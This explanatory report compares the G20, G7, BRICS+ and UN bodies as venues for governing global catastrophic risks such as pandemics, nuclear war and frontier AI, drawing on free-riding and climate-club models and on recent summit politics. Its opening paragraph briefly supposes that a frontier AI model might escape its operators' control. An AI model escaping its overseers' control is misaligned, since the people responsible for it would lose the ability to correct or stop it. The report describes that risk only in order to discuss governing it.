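# The G20, BRICS+ and the United Nations as venues for governing global catastrophic risk

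## Small groups of states and universal institutions: members, rules and terms

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm to people across the whole world. Pandemics are the best-documented example. The influenza pandemic that began in 1918 killed tens of millions of people. Another example is a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, because the smoke could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests far from any target. Much of the worry about technology concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. Such a model might escape its operators' control, or help a few people make a weapon that once only a state could make.

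A government that pays to watch for new viruses, or slows its own AI companies down, protects everyone but bears the cost alone. Other governments then have a reason to free-ride, which means benefiting without contributing. So governments seek commitments from one another. They can do this through a universal institution, which any state may join, such as the United Nations (UN) or the World Health Organization (WHO). They can also use a minilateral forum, where a limited number of states, chosen by one another, meet to cooperate. The best known are the G20, the G7 and BRICS. Both kinds of body can produce rules or promises, but much of their work is what political scientists call agenda-setting, which means getting a problem discussed, defined and assigned to someone before any rule exists.

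### Where the word "minilateralism" comes from

Stewart Patrick's *The New “New Multilateralism”* (2015) credits the political economist Miles Kahler with coining the word “minilateralism” in 1992 and the journalist Moisés Naím with popularizing it in 2009. The two used it differently. Kahler was describing the decades after 1945, when a few large powers settled matters among themselves inside institutions formally open to many. Naím, then the editor of *Foreign Policy*, was frustrated by global talks on trade and climate that never finished. He proposed bringing together the smallest number of countries that could make a real difference to a given problem.

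The practice is older than either usage. Patrick traces the G7 to a summit of Western market democracies at Rambouillet, France, in 1975. He sees the current number of such groups, and the extent to which governments rely on them, as new.

Definitions of minilateralism vary. The World Economic Forum's *What is 'minilateralism' and why is it on the rise?* emphasizes shared interests over shared values, and its examples include alliances with companies and charities. The G7 would hardly fit that definition, since Patrick describes its members as having broadly similar values as well as similar interests. It is safer to define a minilateral group as a few states that decide who else can join.

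### Six bodies side by side

The G20, the G7 and BRICS have no founding treaties or permanent secretariats. In each, one member holds the presidency for a year, hosting the forum, proposing the agenda and drafting the texts. Before a summit, the leaders' negotiators, called sherpas, work through the draft together. They decide by consensus rather than by vote, so a text passes only if no member objects. The resulting declaration is a political promise that no parliament ratifies and no court can enforce.

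The UN General Assembly, the UN Security Council and the World Health Assembly, which governs the WHO, were all established by treaty and have voting rules and permanent staff.

| Body | Began | Members | Chair | How it decides | Secretariat | Legal force of its texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 | 1999 (ministers), 2008 (leaders) | 19 countries, the European Union, the African Union | United States in 2026 | Consensus | None | Not binding |
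| G7 | 1975 | 7 countries; the European Union takes part | France in 2026 | Consensus | None | Not binding |
| BRICS | 2006 (ministers), 2009 (leaders) | 11 countries on most lists, plus 10 partners | India in 2026 | Consensus | None | Not binding |
| UN General Assembly | 1945 | 193 countries | A president, elected yearly | Majority; two-thirds on important questions | UN Secretariat | Mostly recommendations |
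| UN Security Council | 1945 | 5 permanent and 10 elected countries | Changes monthly | Nine votes and no veto | UN Secretariat | Decisions bind all UN members |
| World Health Assembly | 1948 | All WHO members | A president, elected yearly | Majority; two-thirds on important questions | WHO Secretariat | Depends on the type of text |

### The G20 and the G7

The G20 began in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. The G7's finance ministers chose whom to invite. National leaders first met as the G20 in November 2008. Patrick and Klein (2023) write in *United Nations, Divided World* that the leaders declared it the "premier forum" for global economic coordination the following year, and that its member countries accounted for about two-thirds of the world's population and over four-fifths of its output and trade.

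The G20 has 21 members: 19 countries and two regional organisations, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. The countries are Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States holds the presidency in 2026 and has scheduled the leaders' summit in Miami for 14 and 15 December. The United Kingdom takes over in 2027. No charter sets out what members are entitled to, and the United States has been able to keep South Africa out of the 2026 meetings.

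The G20 can partly make up for its lack of a secretariat. Its presidency can ask organisations that have staff, such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), to write papers or follow up on a decision. Its leaders can also create new bodies, as they did after the 2008 crash with the Financial Stability Board, which works on regulating large financial institutions.

The G7 is a smaller group of more similar states: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It became the G8 when Russia joined in the late 1990s, but the other members suspended Russia in 2014 after it seized Crimea. In 2015, Patrick thought the G7 had become more relevant, although many people had expected the G20 to make it obsolete. He attributed this to the United States' disappointment with the weak agreements that the G20 tended to reach because its members were so varied.

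### BRICS, its partners and "BRICS+"

BRICS takes its name from "BRIC", an acronym that Jim O'Neill of Goldman Sachs coined in 2001 for Brazil, Russia, India and China, four economies that he expected to drive growth. The four countries' foreign ministers first met as a group in 2006 and their leaders in 2009, and South Africa joined in 2011. At Johannesburg in 2023, the leaders invited six more countries: Argentina, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Argentina declined the invitation, and Indonesia joined the group in January 2025.

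The usual official count of BRICS members is eleven, including Saudi Arabia, whose membership is unclear. BRICS Brasil's *About the BRICS*, from the website of Brazil's 2025 presidency, includes it. So does *BRICS an expanding platform that has evolved as a significant global force* (2026), published by the news agency IANS two days before the New Delhi summit of September 2026. But *BRICS 2025*, from India's Ministry of External Affairs, lists only Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the UAE as having joined in 2024. The sources likely differ because Saudi Arabia has never clearly accepted membership. Transcend's *BRICS 2026* describes it as slow to take up full membership.

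The partner countries are easier to identify. In BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), the leaders welcomed ten by name: Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. In the opening paragraphs of the New Delhi Declaration of BRICS (2026), they thanked the partner countries without naming them and welcomed no new ones. The news agency IANS listed the same ten that week.

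BRICS Brasil's *Frequently Asked Questions about the BRICS* sets out what a partner may do. Partners are invited to sessions of the summit and the foreign ministers' meeting. They may attend other meetings if the members agree by consensus, and they may endorse the final texts. Maiva D'Auria, writing for the Brazilian presidency's site, reported that Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba endorsed the 2025 declaration and a separate statement on the governance of artificial intelligence. Partners are not part of the consensus, so they cannot block decisions.

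"BRICS+" usually means the BRICS members and partner countries together. Diplomats also use "BRICS Plus" more narrowly, for a session to which the presidency invites countries from outside its own region, a practice China began in 2017. A country can therefore attend such a session without being a partner.

BRICS leaders admit both members and partners by consensus. The original members also negotiated criteria for the 2024 expansion. A candidate had to have good relations with every existing member, support reform of the UN and its Security Council, and impose no unilateral sanctions, a condition that would rule out the United States.

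Basu (2026), in *BRICS at 20 and what the 18th Summit is about*, puts the eleven BRICS countries at 49.5 percent of the world's population and 40 percent of its GDP. According to BRICS Brasil, the GDP figure is measured at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. The share is smaller at market exchange rates.

Consensus in BRICS has become harder to reach with both Iran and the UAE as members. In July 2025 the leaders condemned the military strikes on Iran that had begun the month before. In September 2026 they reached agreement only after negotiating over differences between the two countries on the conflict in West Asia, according to Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026). In paragraph 28 of the declaration, available in Chinese as BRICS's *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（全文）* (2026), the leaders expressed deep concern about rising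 tension, restated that each country kept its own national position, and asked all parties for restraint without naming any of them. When members cannot agree even on wording like this, the presidency can publish a chair's statement in its own name, as happened at the foreign ministers' meeting in New Delhi in May 2026.

The BRICS presidency has so far followed the order of the letters in the acronym. The New Indian Express reported in *BRICS chairship passes to China as PM Modi calls for ‘concrete results’* (2026) that China will host in 2027. BRICS itself has no treaty, but its members can sign one when they want a lasting arrangement, as they did at Fortaleza in 2014 to set up the New Development Bank, which lends for infrastructure and development.

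### The UN and the World Health Assembly

UN membership is open to any state, but the General Assembly admits new members only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an application.

Each of the 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly. Most questions need a simple majority, while important ones, such as those of peace and security, need two-thirds of the members present and voting. The Assembly adopts most of its resolutions without a vote, but because a vote is possible, no single state can block a text as it could in the G20. In exchange, the members gave the Assembly little power to bind them. Its resolutions are mostly recommendations, and the main exceptions concern the UN's own affairs, especially its budget.

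In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted to open negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, despite opposition from the United States and Russia. A UN conference adopted the treaty the following July with 122 states in favour. But the treaty binds only the states that join it, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

The Security Council is a small group inside a universal body, which is fairly close to what Kahler had in mind. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects ten others for two-year terms. A substantive decision needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. Under the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, all UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. States may use armed force only in self-defence or with the Council's authorisation.

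The fifteen members of the UN Security Council can make law for all other states. In 2004, through resolution 1540, they obliged every state to adopt laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups. No small group of states outside the UN has this power. But any one of the Council's five permanent members can veto such a resolution, and the General Assembly cannot overturn the veto. In April 2022 the Assembly resolved to hold a debate after each veto, which Patrick and Klein cite as an example of what developing countries can do with their numbers.

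Two-thirds of UN members, including the Security Council's five permanent members, must ratify a Charter amendment to change the Council's membership. At Rio the BRICS leaders asked for more developing countries on the Council, and China and Russia supported Brazil and India's wish "to play a greater role" in it. That wording does not commit them to supporting a permanent seat for either country, and Patrick and Klein report that China and Russia oppose any new permanent members.

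The World Health Assembly meets every year in Geneva. It can make non-binding recommendations, and it can adopt treaties by a two-thirds vote, such as the Pandemic Agreement of 2025, which bind only the states that accept them. It also has the more unusual power to adopt regulations by simple majority on certain subjects, including measures to stop diseases from crossing borders. These regulations bind every WHO member that does not opt out before a deadline. The International Health Regulations, which require states to report outbreaks that may concern other countries, were adopted under this rule. States can also leave the WHO, which had 194 members at the start of 2025. The United States gave notice then that it would leave, and did so a year later.

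### Legitimacy, compliance and effectiveness

Input legitimacy is acceptance based on who took part in a decision and how they made it, while output legitimacy is acceptance based on whether the decision solves the problem. A small island state may accept a General Assembly resolution because it had a vote, and may accept a G20 bank rescue, in which it had no say, because it ended the panic.

Compliance means doing what one has promised, while effectiveness means solving the problem the promise addressed. A government that pledged to hold a workshop on pandemics and held it has fully complied, even if the workshop made no one safer.

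## Why fewer members may agree on more, and when that fails

The case for small groups rests partly on the poor record of large ones. In his 2009 essay *Minilateralism*, Naím pointed out that the last successful global trade deal dated from 1994, when 123 countries agreed to create the World Trade Organization. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change had 184 ratifications by 2009, but the United States had stayed out and many of the countries that joined had missed their targets. Naím called the number of countries needed to make a real difference the "magic number", which varies with the problem.

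Naím suggested the G20 for trade, because of its share of the world economy, and the 20 largest polluters for climate change, which emitted 75 percent of greenhouse gases. He suggested 21 countries for nuclear proliferation and about a dozen for African poverty. He expected the excluded countries to call this undemocratic, but answered that deadlock was worse and that any country willing to follow a group's rules should be free to join later.

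Naím claimed that a few countries would agree more easily and that they could do most of the work. Simple calculations with made-up numbers help show when each claim is true.

### Vetoes

Suppose each government has a 98 percent chance of accepting a draft text and decides independently of the others. The chance that all 20 members of a small forum accept it, as consensus requires, is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67 percent. With 193 members, as in the UN General Assembly, the chance is about 2 percent.

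The decision rule matters as much as the size. If the 193 states decide by simple majority, the same text is practically certain to pass. A large membership can even help. Suppose each government has a 60 percent chance of supporting the text. A majority vote then succeeds about 76 percent of the time among 20 states and more than 99 percent of the time among 193, because the share in favour varies less in a large group. Under consensus, the text would have almost no chance in either group.

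Real governments do not decide independently. Allies often refuse together, which makes a large group's odds of consensus better than 2 percent. Some governments are also far more likely to refuse than others. Adding one member with even odds of refusing would halve a group's chance of consensus, about as much as adding 34 ordinary members would. A small forum with one determined opponent can therefore be less likely to reach consensus than a much larger one without any. Naím himself became disappointed with the G20. In a 2013 article, *The G20 is a Sad Sign of Our Uncooperative World*, he complained that the room for consensus had shrunk as more parties, with more varied interests, took part. He still saw minilateralism as a way forward.

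Nuclear diplomacy has used both consensus and majority voting. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and five that had them agreed to pursue disarmament. Its members decide by consensus. Dee (2024), in *Minilateralism and effective multilateralism in the global nuclear order*, recounts that only two of the treaty's review conferences between 1995 and 2022, those of 2000 and 2010, produced an agreed plan. Russia blocked the text in 2022. Supporters of disarmament had by then turned to the General Assembly for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Majority voting lets supporters adopt a text over opponents' objections, but it gives those opponents no reason to take part, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the ban treaty.

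### Free-riding

Even a group that agrees easily has to deal with states that would do better by staying out. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) works out how many states would join a treaty that nobody can force them to sign.

In another illustrative example, 20 identical states can each contribute to something that benefits them all, such as a stable climate. A state that contributes gives up 6.5 units and provides every state, including itself, with a benefit of 1 unit. A state acting alone would give up 6.5 units to get 1 back, so none contributes. If all 20 contributed, each would receive 20 units and give up 6.5, for a net gain of 13.5 each and 270 in total.

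Barrett assumes that states that sign a treaty then choose whatever is best for them as a group and always keep their word. If six states sign and contribute, each receives 6 and gives up 6.5, so they would rather do nothing. If seven sign, each receives 7 and gives up 6.5, so they contribute and each gains 0.5. None of the seven wants to leave, because the other six would then stop contributing and the leaver would lose its 0.5.

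An outsider receives 7 and gives up nothing. As the eighth member, it would receive 8 but give up 6.5, leaving it with 1.5. If an eighth state did join, it would want to leave, since the other seven would carry on without it. So exactly seven states join. Together they gain 3.5 and the 13 outsiders gain 91, for a total of 94.5, about a third of the gain from full cooperation.

In general, the number that join is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Changing the cost in the example gives these results:

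| Cost to each contributor | States that join | Total gain from the treaty | Total gain if all 20 contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 52.5 | 350 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 94.5 | 270 |
| 18.5 | 19 | 28.5 | 30 |

Barrett concludes that the international system is worst at cooperating when cooperation is most needed, because hardly any countries join an agreement when there is a lot to gain, although nearly all join when there is little.

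In a version Barrett considers, where the states meet repeatedly, the 20 states still cannot solve this by threatening to stop contributing if one of them cheats. A cheater has to make amends by contributing for one round while the others hold back. With 20 states, each of the others would get 1 in that round, but 13.5 if they forgave the cheater and all contributed at once, so the threat is not believable. With seven states, forgiving would bring each of them only 0.5, so they would carry out the punishment, and the limit is again seven.

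The model is very simple, so its exact numbers should not be taken too seriously. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, noted that economists expected small coalitions because of particular algebraic examples. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, describes a common version in which at most three countries join. He finds that more will join if the members can choose how long their agreement lasts. Countries tend to put off investing in clean technology before a negotiation, because those that have already invested end up with tighter limits. A small coalition prefers a short agreement, hoping that others will join the next one. A country that stays out therefore helps to bring on another round of talks and another delay in investment, which makes staying out less attractive.

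Harstad also discusses why asking for less can attract more members. Governments may have to choose between a demanding agreement among a few and a modest one among many. Which does more good depends on how much participation they gain by lowering the demands.

### Clubs that penalise outsiders

States can also change the payoffs. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) defines a club as a voluntary group whose members share the cost of something that benefits them all. A club works only if every member gains after paying its dues, nobody wants to leave, and the members can exclude or penalise outsiders cheaply. In the proposed climate club, members would keep their carbon prices above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

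Nordhaus simulated this with the world divided into 15 regions. Without a tariff, no region joined. With a minimum price of $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, a 3 percent tariff was enough to secure all the potential gains from cooperation. In one case, with the other rich countries already members, joining cost the United States $8.2 billion a year without a tariff but gained it $44.1 billion a year with a 4 percent tariff. At a minimum price of $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring every region in. Cutting emissions that deeply was so expensive that, at most of the tariffs he tested, most regions preferred to pay the tariff.

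These results assume that outsiders do not retaliate with tariffs of their own, which seems optimistic. Nordhaus accepts that his tariffs would conflict with existing trade law and proposes amending it. Barrett (2008) warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions might lack credibility and legitimacy.

Getting a treaty started is also a problem. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) argue in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that linking trade to a public good creates, at best, a coordination game, in which each state's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. In the example of 20 states, suppose that each treaty member can impose a penalty of 0.5 on each outsider without any loss to itself. With seven members, an outsider loses 3.5 in penalties but still does better than it would by joining. Once twelve have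 joined, every remaining state is better off inside, and the treaty grows to 20. The same penalties can therefore result in a treaty with seven members or one with all 20.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent. Nearly every country joined, and *Earth stewardship* credits part of the treaty's success to its members' threat to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. However, Barrett argues that the benefits of the ban so far exceeded its cost that every industrial country would have wanted to ban these chemicals anyway. Few catastrophic risks can be reduced at such a low cost.

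*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Trager and colleagues to apply the idea to AI. An international organisation would certify whether states enforce safety standards, and states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones to keep their certificates. This trade penalty would give other countries a strong reason to join if the United States and China both took part, but it would probably be weak without those two.

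### Risks that one outsider can cause

In Barrett's model, seven contributors give each state seven-twentieths of the benefit it could have. For some risks, partial participation is less adequate. Suppose ten states could each cause a global disaster, for example by letting an engineered virus escape. Each has a 1 percent chance of doing so in a given year, or 0.1 percent if it follows a set of safety rules.

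With no rules, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 9.6 percent. If eight states follow the rules, it falls to 2.8 percent, and if all ten do, it falls to 1.0 percent. Over ten years, the figures are about 63, 25 and 10 percent. Eight members can therefore remove most of the risk, but most of what remains comes from the two outsiders. Even if the eight eliminated their own risk, the total would still be about 2 percent a year. Dangerous work could also move to the outsiders to avoid the rules, and if that doubled the risk from each of them, the total would rise from 2.8 to 4.7 percent.

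Cutting greenhouse gas emissions resembles Barrett's model. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so a group of large emitters can do a lot of good even if everyone else refuses to help. Paying for vaccine research is similar. Naím's numbers for trade and climate suit such problems because he chose countries by their share of the total.

Nuclear war and the escape of an engineered virus are closer to the example of ten states, since a single source could be enough to cause disaster. It therefore matters most whether the group includes every state that could be that source. The G20 accounts for most of the world's output but includes only six of the nine nuclear-armed states, leaving out Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Naím's group of 21 for nuclear proliferation was meant to include every nuclear-armed country, whether or not the NPT recognised it as a nuclear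 power.

Eradicating a disease also depends on the states that do least, and the group of states needed can be very large. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a study of the campaign against smallpox, describes the fear of "ping-pong smallpox", in which countries would keep reinfecting one another. In 1960, a WHO conference urged all affected countries to run their campaigns at the same time. Brazil and many African countries declined to start vaccinating, which put success in their regions at risk. Dedicated WHO funding from 1967 helped persuade governments to do more. The WHO, a universal institution, overcame the problem by paying reluctant states, whereas Nordhaus would have penalised them.

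Frontier AI could fall into either category. If the danger came only from the most expensive models, an agreement between the few states whose companies can build them might cover most of it. But *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) presents the case for a global regime, partly because bad actors such as terrorists and hackers can move or hide. That case gets stronger as dangerous models become cheaper to copy or run.

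One capable state could address a few risks alone. Diverting an asteroid, for example, would protect everyone, whoever paid for it. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* calls these cases "single best efforts" that one state or a small group can supply. A universal negotiation over such a risk adds little except to give a say to the countries that a failed attempt might harm.

### Forum shopping and other side effects

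The calculations so far treat each group as if it were the only one, but governments can choose among many. Patrick sees advantages in this. Small informal groups can act quickly and adapt easily, and they can take on one manageable part of a problem, such as methane, without waiting for a deal on all of it. Rivals can work together in one group while they quarrel elsewhere. Governments can also draw on the money and expertise of companies and charities, and try out different approaches. But when Patrick surveyed such groups in 2015, he found little firm evidence that they got better results than formal organisations.

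His main worry about the politics was forum shopping, where states take an issue to whichever body is most likely to give them what they want. The United States had long done this and assumed that it could do so better than anyone else. When China set up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015, the Obama administration tried to dissuade Britain, France, Germany and Italy from becoming founding members, but all four joined. Forum shopping can also weaken clubs, because a state that dislikes one club's rules can look for another whose rules it prefers or found its own. If enough large economies do so, the original club's penalty loses its force.

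Weaker states can also choose the forum that suits them, as supporters of a ban on nuclear weapons did when they went to the General Assembly. Governments now disagree about whether the resulting treaty strengthens or undermines the NPT.

Patrick also feared that small groups would draw support away from organisations with permanent staff and expertise, and would be harder to hold to account. Dividing problems among separate groups also makes it harder to trade a concession on one issue for help on another, which diplomats can do at the UN. In *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009), a contributor to the law blog Opinio Juris complained that Naím and the bloggers who responded to him had almost entirely ignored questions of legality.

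Small groups can also strengthen larger bodies. Patrick's example is the Financial Action Task Force, which a few governments created in 1989 because existing institutions were failing to deal with money laundering. The IMF later adopted the task force's standards, and the UN Security Council included them in resolutions.

### When small groups complement universal institutions

Dee's 2024 study looks at when this happens in nuclear governance. It covers groups that emerged between 1970 and 2020, and separates those working inside the NPT negotiations from those working outside them.

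The New Agenda Coalition (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa) works inside the NPT, submitting joint proposals on disarmament to the treaty's conferences. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets standards for exporting nuclear technology, works outside the treaty and meets in private. Non-members have complained that it imposes requirements on them without their participation. Nuclear-armed states started nearly all the outside groups in the study, while countries without nuclear weapons started most of the inside ones.

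An outside group can still contribute to the larger institution. Since the 1970s, the Zangger Committee has worked out which nuclear exports need safeguards under the NPT. It regularly reports to the treaty's conferences, so other members can discuss and use its work.

Dee concludes that small groups complement universal institutions when their members come from different regions and have credibility with countries outside the group. Their discussions can stay private, but Dee recommends that they keep others informed by publishing meeting dates and regular reports. Above all, they need to bring their proposals back to the universal institution, where the rest of the membership can debate and adopt them.

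Dee mainly studied how states work together and whether others see their groups as legitimate, so these conditions are better evidence about how groups win acceptance than about how they reduce nuclear danger. The New Agenda Coalition meets the conditions about as well as any group does, but the nuclear-armed states still haven't carried out most of the disarmament steps that the NPT's members agreed to in 2000 and 2010.

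## How catastrophic risk reaches the G20 agenda and leaves it

The G20 keeps no permanent list of the problems it deals with. Each year's host proposes its own agenda, so a subject that the last host cared about can drop out without anyone voting against it. This makes the forum a poor fit for risks that need decades of attention.

### From priorities to declaration

The United States took over the G20 presidency on 1 December 2025. Two days later, in *America Welcomes a New G20* (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the year's three themes and four working groups, which did not need the other members' approval.

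Members mostly accept that each host sets its own agenda. The South African G20 Presidency surveyed them in 2025 about the first full round of presidencies, and 20 of the 21 replied. Its *G20@20 Review* (2025) found that many defended the host's right to choose, although the lack of continuity from year to year was one of their most common complaints. The main link between hosts is the troika, in which the previous, current and next presidencies consult one another. Fewer than half of the members thought it had followed up old commitments effectively.

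The year's work is divided into two tracks. Finance ministers and central bank governors run the finance track, and the sherpas run the other. Officials do the detailed work in working groups. There were 21 of these in 2025, 15 of them under the sherpas. A group turns a general priority into proposals and often finishes the year with a meeting of the ministers responsible, who can issue their own text. The host can also set up a temporary task force on a question that involves several groups.

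A working group keeps a subject on the G20's agenda between summits, and creating one can take both a crisis and a willing host. G20 leaders made their first commitments on health in 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The health working group followed three years later, when Germany hosted.

Outsiders can only advise the G20. In 2025 it had thirteen official engagement groups, for businesses, trade unions, scientists and others. Think tanks meet as the T20, which writes policy briefs for the governments, but its ideas reach an official text only if a government takes them up. When South Africa asked members whose contributions they valued most, 80 percent named the T20 and 95 percent the business group, but only a quarter thought the G20 consulted these groups effectively.

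The sherpas preparing the 2026 leaders' declaration first met in Washington on 15 and 16 December 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *G20 and Global Governance Innovation E-Consultation Synthesis Report* (2026). According to The Miami Focal's *Doral Prepares for Final Sherpa Meeting Ahead of G20 Leaders' Summit* (2026), their last meeting is due to run from 10 to 12 December 2026, which leaves one full day before the leaders meet.

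Adding a subject to the G20 agenda is much harder than removing one. A government that wants a new subject included needs the host to make room for it and every other member to accept the wording. The host can remove a subject by not convening its working group, and any member can do so by objecting to a sentence in the draft.

*The G20 Agenda Is Shifting from the Global South to America First* (Romero and Patrick, 2025) recounts that US officials reportedly objected during 2025 to terms such as "energy transition" and "universal healthcare". The United States then boycotted the November summit in Johannesburg and pressed the other members not to adopt a declaration without it. President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa secured one anyway at the start of the meeting, and only the United States and Argentina withheld their endorsement. Little more than a week later, the United States became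 the G20 host and could leave those subjects off the agenda.

### The nuclear sentence of 2022

The G20 has no working group on security, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and President Vladimir Putin's hints that he might use nuclear weapons put the subject on its agenda. Indonesia hosted that year's summit in Bali. The G7 countries pressed its president, Joko Widodo, to exclude Russia, but he refused. Russia's participation made it harder to agree on a declaration, but a sentence about nuclear threats would mean more if the government suspected of making them had accepted it.

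Peoples Gazette reported that before the leaders met in November, negotiators did not know whether they would have a joint text. They got one by treating the war and nuclear weapons differently. The leaders wrote that most members strongly condemned the war and that there were "other views and different assessments". In the next paragraph, on international law, all the leaders declared that the "use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible". They agreed that the G20 was not the place to resolve security issues, but justified mentioning them because of their consequences for the world economy.

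The talks on the G20's 2022 Bali declaration were difficult, mainly because of Russia's reservations, according to La Prensa Latina's *Most G20 countries condemn war in Ukraine*. Inquirer's *G20 leaders declaration says deplores Russian aggression against Ukraine* reported that at least three diplomats said members had adopted the text unanimously. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, had left hours earlier. Indonesia's president, Joko Widodo, credited the members' "flexibility", according to Arab News' *G20 declaration in Bali puts Ukraine war’s negative economic impact in focus* (2022).

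Russia probably accepted the sentence on nuclear threats because it conceded little by doing so. The sentence named no country, and Russia denied having threatened anyone. Refusing would also have separated Russia from China and India, which had declined to condemn the invasion at the UN but did not want to be seen tolerating nuclear threats. Xi Jinping had publicly opposed such threats earlier that month. NDTV pointed out that another line in the declaration, "today's era must not be of war", echoed what India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had told Putin in person.

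At New Delhi in 2023 the leaders repeated the sentence on nuclear weapons, according to DW's *G20 communique urges 'all' to honor 'international law'*. But they no longer named Russia in connection with the war, which NDTV (2023) called a "major climbdown". They evidently found it easier to repeat a general principle than to keep criticizing a particular country.

It did not change nuclear policy. All six nuclear-armed members of the G20 still rely on deterrence, which is itself a threat to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances. In November 2024, while G20 leaders were meeting in Rio de Janeiro, Putin approved a new doctrine that widened the circumstances in which Russia might use its nuclear weapons.

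### The task force proposed in 2024

When Brazil hosted the G20 in 2024, a group of researchers tried to make catastrophic risk a G20 subject in its own right by writing a policy brief for T20 Brasil, the Brazilian edition of the G20's think-tank group. They focused on unprecedented disasters, such as the loss of a quarter of the world's population together with the breakdown of critical systems. They argued that existing arrangements were fragmented and had gaps on large volcanic eruptions, advanced AI and solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet).

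The researchers wanted to put the task force inside the working group on disaster risk reduction that the G20 had set up in 2023. G20 leaders would first recognise global catastrophic risk in their declaration and tell the working group to act on it. The group would then either add a seventh item to its programme or widen its existing item on early-warning systems.

The task force would bring together the UN's disaster risk office, other international organisations, academics and civil society groups. It would consult widely, then write a paper defining the risk, identifying who was already dealing with it, and setting out what money and technology governments would need. The G20 would use the task force's recommendations to draw up guidelines on preventing catastrophes and on keeping emergency responses fair and democratic.

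The researchers expected some members to doubt that the subject was relevant to the G20, so they suggested focusing on technical work. Because the G20's strength is in economics, it could take on risks such as the collapse of trade or the financial system and delegate other work to UN bodies. They also hoped for a coordinating body like the Financial Stability Board. That seems optimistic, because governments created the board after a crash had already hurt them all.

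The G20 did not create such a task force. South Africa's three task forces in 2025 covered inclusive growth, food security, and AI and data governance. The disaster risk reduction working group, which would have housed the proposed task force, was in a weak position. In South Africa's review, members generally saw the G20's impact on disaster risk reduction as limited, as they did for culture and tourism, and some proposed merging the group with those on climate and energy. Even with a task force, the researchers might have achieved little, since only 30 percent of members considered task forces effective. In 2026 the United States left disaster risk reduction out of its four working groups.

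### The cuts of 2026

In July 2025, months before the US took over the G20 presidency, sources told reporters that Washington would keep only the leaders' summit and the finance track, and would end groups on energy, health, commerce and the environment (Daily Dispatch, *US eyes back-to-basics revamp of G20 when it assumes presidency next year*, 2025). In the end, Washington kept energy and trade. The Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion* (2026) lists the four groups that replaced the previous 21.

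Cenfri's *G20 navigator* and South Africa's review between them cover the 15 sherpa-track groups of 2025. Only four have a close counterpart in 2026:

| US working group in 2026 | Closest sherpa-track groups in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Trade | Trade and investment |
| Energy Abundance | Energy transitions |
| Innovation | Digital economy; research and innovation |
| Growth and Deregulation | None (it covers finance-track subjects) |
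| No counterpart | Agriculture; anti-corruption; culture; development; disaster risk reduction; education; employment; environment and climate sustainability; health; tourism; women's empowerment |

The groups on health, climate and disasters covered the subjects closest to catastrophic risk. AI stayed on the agenda, but the Innovation group is supposed to identify policies that promote it and strengthen public support for it.

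The public schedule included no meetings of health, agriculture or other sector ministers. The United States recognised only one engagement group, the business group. Think tanks continued the T20 informally but had no US official to receive their proposals.

The administration argues that the G20 had strayed from what the US Department of State's *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (2025) calls its "core mission of driving economic growth and prosperity", and has promised to return to it. Rubio accused South Africa of devoting its presidency to climate change, diversity and aid dependency, and of ignoring US objections to joint texts. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that the G20 had become "the G100". James Lindsay quotes the remark in *The U.S. G20 Presidency*, an article he shares with Sidiropoulos (2025), and notes that 42 countries had sent delegations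 to Johannesburg. He thinks the administration may be right that the G20 needs to focus on core economic issues to stay relevant.

Many others agreed that the G20 was doing too much. In South Africa's survey, 75 percent of members thought it had become less effective, and 80 percent were unhappy with the number of sherpa-track groups. The Center for Global Development (2025), a think tank, called the G20 "bloated" and complained that senior officials wasted weeks negotiating text that had hardly any effect.

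The cuts went well beyond what either G20 members or the Center for Global Development had asked for. Several members suggested merging or pausing the tourism and culture groups. The subjects members most often wanted to keep included health, development, food security, energy and climate, and 90 percent rated the G20's work on health as broadly effective. Governments were rating their own forum, so the scores are probably generous, but that bias applies to every subject and does not explain why health did so much better than tourism. The Center for Global Development would have kept groups on pandemic preparedness, climate and food security, and focused them on financing.

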